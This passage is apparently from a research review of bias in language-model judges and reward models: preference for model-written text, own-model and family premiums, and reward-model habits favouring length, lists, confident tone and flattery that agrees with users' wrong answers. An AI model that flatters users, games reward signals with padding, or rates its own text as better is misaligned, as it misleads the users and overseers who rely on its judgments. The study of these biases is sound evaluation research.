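If models share a preference for model-written text, it should appear when they choose between descriptions written by a model and by a person. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) borrowed a design from research on hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. The study kept the product or scientific paper the same and varied whether a person or a model wrote the description.

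One study used 109 products from an online shop. GPT-4 reduced each seller's description to a list of features without promotional language, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then wrote a new description from the list. For 100 scientific papers, the model read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the original length. Without an instruction on length, the models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones.

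Eight judges saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and had to recommend one of the products or choose which paper to include in a literature review. The instructions asked about the product or paper, not the writing, so a consistent preference for the model-written version means the prose affected the judge's opinion of the thing described. Research assistants faced the same choices without knowing who had written the descriptions, and could also say they had no preference.

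The table shows how often judges and people chose the model-written description:

| Model-written text | Average of eight judges | People, all answers | People who had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 product descriptions | 67% | 29% | 34% |
| GPT-4 product descriptions | 83% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 58% | 46% | 53% |
| GPT-4 abstracts | 73% | 60% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues compare the judges with the middle column, which counts "no preference" as a choice against the model's text. The last column is a fairer comparison because the judges' figures also leave out answers without a clear choice. Using it changes little for products, where the gap between judges and people is still 33 to 53 percentage points, but it reduces the gap for abstracts from 12 or 13 points to between 5 and 8.

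The researchers consider the product results good evidence of a bias against human writers. They consider the abstract results inconclusive, since the models may have written better abstracts. An abstract's style may also be a fair clue to the paper's quality, because the same people usually write both. The human results, which the researchers call preliminary, come from a small group of research assistants.

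The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 added summaries of 250 films. Five models wrote descriptions, and the same five judged them. The judges chose the model-written text more often than people did in all three categories, although people judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, the judges chose it 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

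### Looking for an own-model premium

The same five models wrote and judged the texts, so the data can also show whether a judge especially likes its own model's writing. Żatuchin rebuilt the tables from 21,828 valid choices in the researchers' public files, then used the additive model to estimate this own-model premium.

| Descriptions | Judge's own model chosen | Other models chosen | Own-model premium | 95% confidence interval |
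|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | −0.026 to +0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | −0.046 to +0.027 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | −0.013 to +0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to +0.046 |

Judges chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often than the additive model predicts (a combined premium of +0.019), but none of the premiums is statistically distinguishable from zero. In four of the 15 combinations of author model and description type, the author model favored its own text more than any other judge did. Chance alone would produce about three such cases.

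The analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a combined premium of 0.034 and could easily have missed one of 0.02. Judges may therefore prefer their own writing, but any such preference was small compared with their general preference for model-written text. Judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at rates 41 to 59 points higher than people did.

Ignoring position bias would have given misleading results here. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, the order of the texts decided 72% of the pairs, which pulled the rate at which it chose its own text towards 50%. It seemed to favour its own text 19.5 points less than the comparison results would suggest. Among pairs where the order made no difference, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B seemed to favour its own product descriptions by 12.1 points, but by only 0.2 points once Żatuchin removed the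 pairs that order had decided.

Counting every choice as separate evidence would also have been misleading. A standard regression on individual choices finds a combined premium 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally be convincing. But one judge's verdicts on one author model's texts tend to be correlated, so thousands of verdicts amount to far fewer independent observations. In three runs of the same prompts, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, while its invalid answers rose from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500.

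The main limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Some later judges show clear self-preference, as the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found, but others do not. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than xAI's Grok 4.3 scored them, which is no real difference, and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them.

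The same study shows how strictness can look like self-preference. Gemini scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than the other two judges did. In an analysis that assumes a judge is equally strict with every text, Gemini would appear to favour its own translations, when it may only have been better at spotting poor ones or harsher on them.

Żatuchin also has a business interest in the question. He runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he says it matters to the business whether models share one taste or each prefer their own. If they share one, a company could write a single description to suit them all. The underlying counts are public, so others can check his calculations.

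### Extra preference within a model family

Two models from the same company usually share more training data and methods than models from different companies do. If shared training produces similar preferences, a model used as a judge should rate text by other models from its own company somewhat higher than judges from other companies do.

*Who Judges Matters* tested whether models favor answers from their own family, using four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers by every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. Qwen's judge chose its own family 16.0 points more often than it chose the others, while Yi's chose its own 0.4 points less often. These gaps mostly reflected the quality of the answers rather than bias, as Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

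The researchers then compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. All four families received more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen, 7.6 for Yi and 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for two human annotators' verdicts did not reduce the effect, but this check is limited because the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

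The judges also found text from their own model family more predictable. They gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in that text and 0.25 in text from other families (geometric means). When the researchers controlled for this difference, the family effect fell by 61% but remained statistically significant. Predictability may cause the preference, or shared training may separately make a related model's text both easier to predict and more appealing. The 61% is approximate because the researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

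The judges chose different answers in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. This prevents position bias from looking like family preference, but it also hides any real preference in those pairs. Among pairs where the judge was consistent, the family effect was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 across all pairs. The larger figure isn't a better estimate, because some judges contributed many more consistent pairs than others.

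In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had nine language-model judges and, separately, physicians evaluate medical answers by five models. Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did. In five of six comparisons, judges were also more favourable to other models from their own family. Żatuchin reports that this extra support was 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 points within the Gemma family.

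Other studies measured extra preference for a judge's own model and for its relatives, but found less consistent effects:

| Study | Task | Extra for own model | Extra for relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Żatuchin | Choose between a model's and a person's description | +1.9 points | −2.2 points |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Choose between two models' answers | Not tested | +3.4 to +8.4 points |
| Philipp and colleagues | Evaluate an answer to a clinical question | Positive for four of five models | Positive in five of six comparisons |
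| *PRIMEAPE* | Choose between two models' answers | +10.0 and −3.2 points | −7.0 to +11.0 points |
| Burkert and colleagues | Score a translation from 1 to 5 | +0.035 on the scale | +0.025 on the scale, including own model |

*PRIMEAPE* tested 12 pairings in which a model judged its own answers or those of a related model. In nine, the judge showed extra preference for those answers, and GPT-5 favoured answers by an older GPT-4 model the most. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and marked down that GPT-4 model's answers by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B slightly marked down its own. Averaged over the 12 pairings, the extra preference was larger for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7).

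The effect was much smaller in the translation test by Burkert and colleagues. Its judges compared an English sentence with a version that had been translated into another language and back, and scored only how well the meaning was preserved. The prompt also told them to ignore wording and style, which limited how much their stylistic preferences could affect the scores. Most of the effect came from Google's judge.

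The negative family effect in Żatuchin's analysis is weak evidence against family preference, because it comes from one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The comparison with human text may also have hidden a small effect, because all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, which left limited room for a family preference to raise the rate. Both texts also described the same product from the same facts, whereas two models answering an open question may choose different facts, examples and advice.

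According to Żatuchin's summary, Xu, Li and Jiang's *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that self-preference in judging résumés varied between models and was strongest in a few of the most capable ones.

### What comparing judges cannot reveal

All these family effects come from comparing judges with other judges, which cancels any preference they all share. Suppose people would give a manuscript 5 out of 10. Four models each add 1.5 points because they prefer model-written text, and the one that wrote the manuscript adds another 0.2. It gives the manuscript 6.7, and the other three give it 6.5. The difference would still be 0.2 if the shared bonus were 4 points or zero, so the comparison can't measure that bonus, even with more judges that share the preference.

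To measure a shared preference for model-written text, researchers need human-written text and human judgments of how the two compare in quality. Laurito and colleagues had both. Other studies collect human judgments but cancel them out in the calculation. *PRIMEAPE*, for example, also subtracts the preferences of six unrelated judges. If the judge chooses a related model's answers 60% of the time, people 45% and the unrelated judges 52%, the result is (60 − 45) − (52 − 45), or 8 points. The 45 cancels out, so the result excludes the 7 points by which the unrelated judges also exceeded people.

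*PRIMEAPE* also found that the five most accurate judges agreed more with each other than with people. Their average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. In 8.9% of cases, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed, most often on overall quality, naturalness and relevance. One person annotated each pair of answers and another reviewed the annotation, so some of these cases may reflect an unusual human opinion.

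Judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much (kappa 0.30) as judges from different families (kappa 0.29). If each company's models had their own taste, agreement within families should have been clearly higher.

Comparing model judges with people can also reveal preferences that the judges share about different models' writing. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares judges with visitors who voted on a public website. All the judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, which comparing the judges only with each other would not have shown. But Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet favoured their own company's systems, while Claude Haiku marked them down. The study doesn't claim that the voters were right.

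*DiscoX* (2025) compares the scores that human experts and three model judges gave to translations. The experts gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations 61.4 points, while the judges gave them between 64.7 and 75.0. Every judge also scored Claude 4's translations higher than the experts did. The judges may share a taste for these translations or may be lenient in general, and the study had no human translations to help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's o3 also ranked its own translations first, while the experts ranked them third.

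Agreement between judges is therefore not enough to show that they are right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same answers. Some difference is expected when judges are compared with the stricter clinician.

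How much a shared taste can affect models' judgments probably depends on the task. In the German medical study by Philipp and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians (kappa 0.694) almost as well as individual physicians agreed with their colleagues (kappa 0.709). Clinical answers can be right or wrong, so judging them leaves less room for taste than choosing between two product descriptions.

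### Agreeing with what a text says

A judge may also prefer a text because it makes the claims the judge would have made. Models trained on the same web pages often learn the same facts, and sometimes the same mistakes. Shared beliefs are a separate cause from shared style, because rewriting a text can change its style without changing its claims.

Tan and colleagues' *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) shows how hard the two are to separate. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 each received questions with two passages, one retrieved by a search system and one written by a model. The study measured how strongly each model relied on the second. Żatuchin applied the additive model to these results and found an own-model premium of +0.148, far larger than in the product, paper and film data.

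The table gives the average bias towards the model-written passage:

| Who wrote the passage | Average bias towards it |
|---|---|
| The same model that read it | 0.595 |
| Another model from the same family | 0.555 |
| A model from the other family | 0.393 |

Models relied on passages by another model in their family almost as much as on their own, and much less on passages from the other family. Żatuchin points out that a model writing a passage from memory repeats what it has already learned. Suppose GPT-4 has learned that a bridge opened in 1932, but the retrieved page gives 1934. GPT-4's passage will give 1932, and GPT-4 will probably rely on that passage later. If GPT-3.5 also learned 1932 and the Llama models learned 1934, GPT-3.5 will rely on the passage and the Llama models won't, even if none of them recognises the writing.

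The premium is uncertain because the study had only four models. Its confidence interval runs from +0.001 to +0.296, and the family effect is not statistically significant. But the result is compatible with the lack of a clear premium for products. The models wrote the product descriptions from a list of facts, so they had little room to add their own beliefs.

*LLMs Are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Żatuchin also cites, found that models favoured their own text when the prompt concerned style, but not when they had to use passages to answer factual questions. If agreement with a model's own beliefs always determined its preference, it should have favoured its own passages on those questions too.

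Models from different companies can share beliefs. *Who Judges Matters* cites Goel, Struber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which found that judges favour models that behave similarly to themselves. Shared beliefs would explain this, since models that give similar answers presumably agree on many facts. But models can behave similarly for other reasons, so the finding doesn't settle whether shared beliefs cause the preference.

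The 61% fall in the family effect in *Who Judges Matters* doesn't settle it either, because either a text's wording or its claims can make it predictable. The researchers also measured how similar the texts were in overall meaning and style, but this similarity did not predict the judges' choices. The measure could easily miss a single disputed fact or a habit such as using lists.

Experiments that remove differences in style are more informative. In *Beyond the Surface*, Żatuchin, Chen, Wang and colleagues reduced self-preference by a third to a half by rewriting both answers in one style. Mahbub and Feng found that self-preference increased when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer. The two results conflict on the role of style, but in both, some preference remained when the styles matched, as it would if the judge agreed with the content of its own answer.

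A judge that knows the date of a battle should mark down a text that gets it wrong, so favouring texts that agree with its beliefs is not always a bias. But when the belief is false or the question is still open, the judge may treat a well-supported disagreement as an error. Several judges with the same false belief would all penalise the same correct text, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

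To test the effect of belief separately from style, researchers could ask a judge a question, then show it two passages by the same human writer that differ only in the answer. A judge that consistently prefers the passage matching its own answer is responding to the claim, because the style is the same in both. A second test could use two models from different companies that prefer each other's text. If shared belief causes this preference, it should be stronger on questions where the models gave the same answer. If shared style causes it, it should be about equally strong whether or not they agreed.

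## Habits learned from reward models

Judges from different companies may also share preferences because developers trained them all to score well with reward models. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, a language model trained on those scores will tend to write such answers, and may also rate them highly when it acts as a judge. It would then rate its own text highly even without recognizing it.

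### Learning a score from choices

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have modified to output a single number instead of text. It reads a prompt and an answer, and that number, r, is its score for the answer. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt rather than correct scores, with a record of which answer a person or another model preferred.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

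P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices in the data have high predicted probabilities. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 points to every answer to a prompt would not change them.

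Preference data record which answer people chose but not why. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a structure such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Suppose people chose an answer with a list over one without in 65.5% of comparisons. A reward model that could detect only whether an answer had a list would fit these choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points. People may have chosen the answers with lists because they were clearer or more complete, but this model would give the same bonus to a list of nonsense. A real reward model processes the whole answer and can also learn to reward clarity and completeness, but training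 does little to separate these qualities from lists when they usually occur together.

A reward model can learn to favour longer answers in the same way. Suppose it adds 0.4 points for the longer of two answers whose content is worth 1.5 points each. The scores are 1.9 and 1.5, so the longer answer wins 60% of the time (σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60) although the two are equally good. If the longer answer's content is worse by 0.3 points, it still wins 52% of the time (σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52). The shorter answer becomes the favourite only when the longer one's content is more than 0.4 points worse.

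### From a small bonus to a habit

Developers then train a language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for where this training ends if it runs to completion:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model drift further.

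Suppose that before training the model was equally likely to write either answer in the length example, and that β is 0.2. The bonus of 0.4 makes the longer answer exp(0.4 / 0.2), or 7.4, times as likely as the shorter one, so the model writes it 88% of the time. The reward model predicted that people would choose it only 60% of the time. The model would write even the longer answer with worse content 62% of the time. Real training usually stops before this point, but it still shifts the model toward longer answers.

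Another common method discards the scores and keeps only the reward model's choice between answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using two answers about why leaves change colour. One is long, uses bold type and invents an "autumn hormone". The other is short and correct. A reward model called FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores give the false answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred. But a developer who keeps only the choice would label the false answer as better and train on it.

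Shinoda and colleagues had FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM, pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They then trained two language models on the picks. With GRM's picks, answers to test questions became 11% longer for Llama 3 8B and 18% longer for Gemma 2 9B. With FsfairX's picks, they became 20% and 28% longer. Some of the added length may be justified, since both language models also won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, though another GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

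### What reward models favour

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested features one at a time by having GPT-4o rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They also rewrote the plain version, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four reward models and three general-purpose models then chose between the versions for 100 questions per feature. Three people also judged each pair. On average, the models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

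The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists. A high rate of disagreement doesn't always mean a strong bias, because two raters choosing at random would also disagree half the time. The direction of the choices is more informative. Across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's, which means that people slightly disliked the features the model favored.

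Older and newer reward models can have opposite biases about length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on three solutions to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a correct one padded to about 477. A model with no length bias would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one was padded. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes chose the short wrong solution instead. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and apparently overcorrected.

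The newer models penalise padding in the maths test but may still favour longer answers in ordinary conversation. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from public votes in which people had preferred the shorter of two answers, and that answer was no more heavily formatted than the other. Five reward models agreed with people in only 20% to 51% of cases. One of the lowest scores, 22.9%, came from a small model in the Skywork family, which also includes three of the four newer models in the maths test. Reward models may treat the two cases differently because the extra words in the maths test were deliberate padding, while longer answers in conversation often contain more content.

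Fein and colleagues tested the effect of a confident tone by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and leaving others direct. All five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one, though the hedged answer was more honest. When they hedged the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

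The test for flattery used only questions on which the reward model preferred the correct answer, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but it chose the correct answer only 60% of the time even when the user had suggested it. Its verdicts were unstable, so the 63% is probably not all flattery. AllenAI's newer reward model is a better example, because it agreed with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58% of the time when they were wrong.

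Reward models may also favour the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to calculate how predictable each answer was. For each language model, they subtracted the typical predictability under the others, to correct for text that is easy for every model to predict. The difference indicates how much the answer resembles that model's own writing. Across 4,800 answers, the average strength of the correlation between this measure and the reward was about 0.1, whichever reward model they used. For individual language models, the correlation reached a strength of between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative.

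A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers, and one of 0.4 for 16%. Some models' styles raise the ranking of their answers a little, while others lower it. The GPT and Claude families could not be tested because the method needs probabilities that are not released for them. Earlier work found that reward models rank answers slightly higher when they come from the language model the reward model was built from. A developer that builds its reward model from its own language model might therefore be rewarding a family style from the start.

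### Correcting one habit at a time

The obvious remedy is to subtract a feature from the score. Shinoda and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on a benchmark with three groups of pairs. In the easy group, the better answer also has the more elaborate style. In the hard group, the better answer is plainer, and a normal group lies between the two. The table gives FsfairX's accuracy in each group and the average of all three:

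| Correction | Easy (better answer is more elaborate) | Normal | Hard (better answer is plainer) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtract a fitted curve of reward against length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues' own method | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve made a reward model that favoured elaborate answers favour plain ones instead, without changing its overall accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues' method, which holds a small share of the model's internal units at their typical values, did not cause this trade-off, but it also didn't help the model judge plain answers.

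Lamparth and colleagues tested the same fitted curve on five reward models. Across a collection of prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model in use compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer models ended up preferring shorter answers. In three of the four, the new preference was stronger than the original one.

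A correction can also move a bias to another feature. In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every token Llama wrote. With the strongest penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so anyone looking only at that test would have thought the correction had worked. Training without a length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was probably the cause.

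Correcting one bias can shift a language model toward another, which one group of researchers calls reward bias substitution. For example, hedges add words and the reward model dislikes them, so a language model under pressure to be brief gains twice by dropping them. Flattery could increase for a similar reason. In 14,375 responses by eight models to online posts whose writers had behaved badly, the responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, flattery did not clearly increase in the group's own training run. The group also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to show whether the bias had been removed or replaced by another.

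Other corrections show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had been given more of the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, where the models had already matched people. Liu and colleagues edited several features at once and chose them separately for each dataset. On the test where people had preferred the shorter answer, average accuracy across five models rose by 15.7 points when one feature was edited and by 18.0 when several were. Editing several features raised accuracy from about 33% to about 51%, which is no better than guessing.

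Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias about length and hedging by deleting one direction from a reward model's internal activity, which lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by less than 1 point. The same method failed for flattery because it also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right. They expect it to fail for model style too, since style is hard to separate from content.

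### From the reward model to the judge

These experiments show how a reward model's preferences can change what a language model writes, but they don't show that those preferences change how it judges text. Developers typically apply the reward to the model's own answers, so the model might learn to write confidently without learning to prefer confident answers from others. An effect on judgment is still plausible because the same network does both jobs. A model that has learned over thousands of examples which answers earn rewards may draw on that when asked which of two answers is better.

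If language models learn both how to write and what to prefer from reward models, their self-preference depends on how much the reward models differ between companies. When the reward models have similar habits, each judge will like every company's text and won't favor its own model's text over other models'. When one company's reward model has an unusual habit, its language model will write that way and prefer text written that way, so it will favor its own text. This explanation fits either finding, so studies that only measure whether models favor their own text over other models' can't confirm or refute it. A better test is whether self-preference changes with the model's training or the style of the text.

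### Testing style and training against gold judgments

*Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, measures a judge's bias with a DBG score, which is how much more often the judge chooses its own answers than a gold judge does. If a judge chooses its own answers 60% of the time and a neutral panel chooses them 50% of the time, the score is 10 points. The gold judge was a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the judges being tested came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Gemini and Gemma are both Google models, so the panel was not fully independent. On 100 pairs of answers, people and the panel gave the stronger model nearly the same win rate, 63% and 66%, but they chose the same answer in only 74% of pairs.

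The DBG score builds on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the judge's own answer is better by δ, and the judge adds a bonus b for its own text, the score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). A bonus of 0.4 adds 10 points when the answers are equally good, but 3.6 points when the judge's own answer is better by 2, because that answer would have won 88% of the time anyway. So equal favouritism can produce very different scores. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 0.6, but the panel had given its answers 92.4% of the wins, which left little room for a higher score.

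The subtraction also removes any preference that the judge shares with the panel, so the DBG score can detect a habit peculiar to one model, but not one that all the models learned from reward models.

A weak judge can appear to prefer its own answers when it is only guessing. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, had a DBG score of 41.7 when judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But if the small model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it guessed on every pair, it would score 42 with no preference for its own answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same data, the three smallest Qwen judges showed no surplus preference for their own text. The surplus was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for 14B and 11.9 for 32B, so by this measure the larger judges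 were more biased.

The same doubt affects the study's most direct test of training. If preference training causes self-preference, an assistant should be more biased than the base model it came from. Llama 3.1 8B instead scored 25.6 points as a base model and 0.2 as an assistant. However, the base model had to learn the task from two examples in its prompt and was probably a poor judge, so its high score may reflect guessing, as with the smallest Qwen model. The result still doesn't support the explanation, and it shows that a model can have a measured preference for its own text before any preference training.

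To test style, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same manner, either attractive or humorous, and then measured the DBG scores again:

| Judge | Shared style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, assistant | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
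| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The reductions of 30% to 61% are consistent with much of the preference coming from style, but they could also come from a change in quality, because a strong model that rewrites a weak model's answer may improve it. If DeepSeek-V3's rewriting raised the 8B model's deserved win rate from 31% to 43%, the gap between that rate and the 50% given by a judge that guessed would fall from 19 points to 7, even though the judge had no preference for any style. To check that rewriting kept the meaning, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the answers before and after, and the two sets overlapped heavily. However, a corrected fact or a removed contradiction might not show up in such a plot.

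To test the effect of the judge's training, the researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The trained models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1, respectively. The paper gives two pairs of earlier scores for models with the same names, 10.5 and 2.1 in one sentence and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first pair probably belongs to the base models. Both scores fell whichever pair is used, so judges with the same training data favour their own text less.

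This fits the idea that training sets a judge's preferences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reward models, because the two models learned from example conversations with no reward model involved. Shared examples would also make their answers more alike, giving a judge less reason to favour its own. Some bias remained, and the researchers suggest that habits from the original training on web text persist.

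Their last analysis measures the judge's attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier token as it processes a text. The researchers averaged the attention that the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave to their own and each other's answers. Both versions gave more attention to the assistant's answers, possibly because those were better. Each version also gave its own answers more attention than the other version gave them. The researchers think this may contribute to self-preference.

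Extra attention to its own answers could bias a model's verdict without the model recognizing its own writing, but the evidence is thin. It comes from two closely related models, and the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changed the verdict. A model might also attend more to a sentence because it contains an error. The assistant version, whose DBG score was as low as 0.2, also gave its own answers extra attention, so the attention doesn't always lead to a biased verdict.

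### General-purpose judges and human raters

Most of the detailed measurements above come from reward models, but general-purpose models show some of the same habits when they act as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. They also differed from people most on length and vagueness. GPT-4o had written both versions in every pair, so a preference for its own text can't explain these choices.

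Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, ran the same test on seven reward models and eleven general-purpose judges. They took pairs of responses with a known human preference and added an irrelevant feature, such as an invented citation or an assertive "undoubtedly". They counted only pairs that the judge had decided correctly before the change, to separate bias from ordinary mistakes. Both kinds of judge had significant biases, and the features that swayed them varied from judge to judge.

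General-purpose judges can also pass these habits on. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma, which was told to judge by Anthropic's principles for Claude. Those principles discourage flattery, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. Training a new language model on those scores would therefore reward flattery. The features in this reward model are explicit, so the researchers could reduce the effect by penalising flattery directly.

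None of this proves that general-purpose judges got their habits from reward models. Their preference for confident prose could come from web text, where confident writing is common. A preference for length alone also can't explain why judges favor model-written text, since they sometimes choose short model-written papers over longer human ones.

People share some of these habits but not others. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people preferred lists about as often as the reward models did, so a judge that prefers lists would agree with its human raters. Soumik's annotators had only a slight preference for formatted answers. The results may differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues added just a list to an answer, while Soumik also added headings and bold type. Reward models may well have learned to prefer lists from real human choices and then exaggerated that preference.

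Lee and colleagues found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) that model judges, unlike people, mark down expressions of uncertainty. An author who writes that an experiment "does not show whether the result holds in the field" could lose points with a model judge but not with a human reader.

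## What each explanation predicts for scientific manuscripts

The explanations that survive the experiments on short answers disagree about what a reviewer model should do with a manuscript. To compare them, suppose Claude Opus reviews five papers on one research question, such as whether a cheaper way of training an image classifier works as well as the usual one:

- a person's paper about that person's own study
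- the same paper after a GPT model has polished the prose
- a paper by a GPT model about a study that the model devised
- a paper by Claude Sonnet, a related model, about a study that it devised
- a paper by Claude Opus about a study that it devised

Suppose also that all five papers deserve a 5 out of 10. Any lasting difference between their average scores is then bias.

### From each cause to a score

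If a reviewer model gives higher scores to predictable text, scores should rise in steps from the human-written paper to the polished one, and then to those by GPT, Sonnet and Opus. Researchers could measure each paper's perplexity for Claude Opus beforehand and check whether papers with lower perplexity score higher.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of five assistant models' predictions, meaning how uncertain they were about the next token, as they read responses that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own text. In a comparison of model sizes, the gap between a model's own text and other models' text was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. That is like having 10% to 33% fewer plausible next tokens to choose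 from. A small reviewer model should therefore show little extra preference for its own paper, and a large one should show more.

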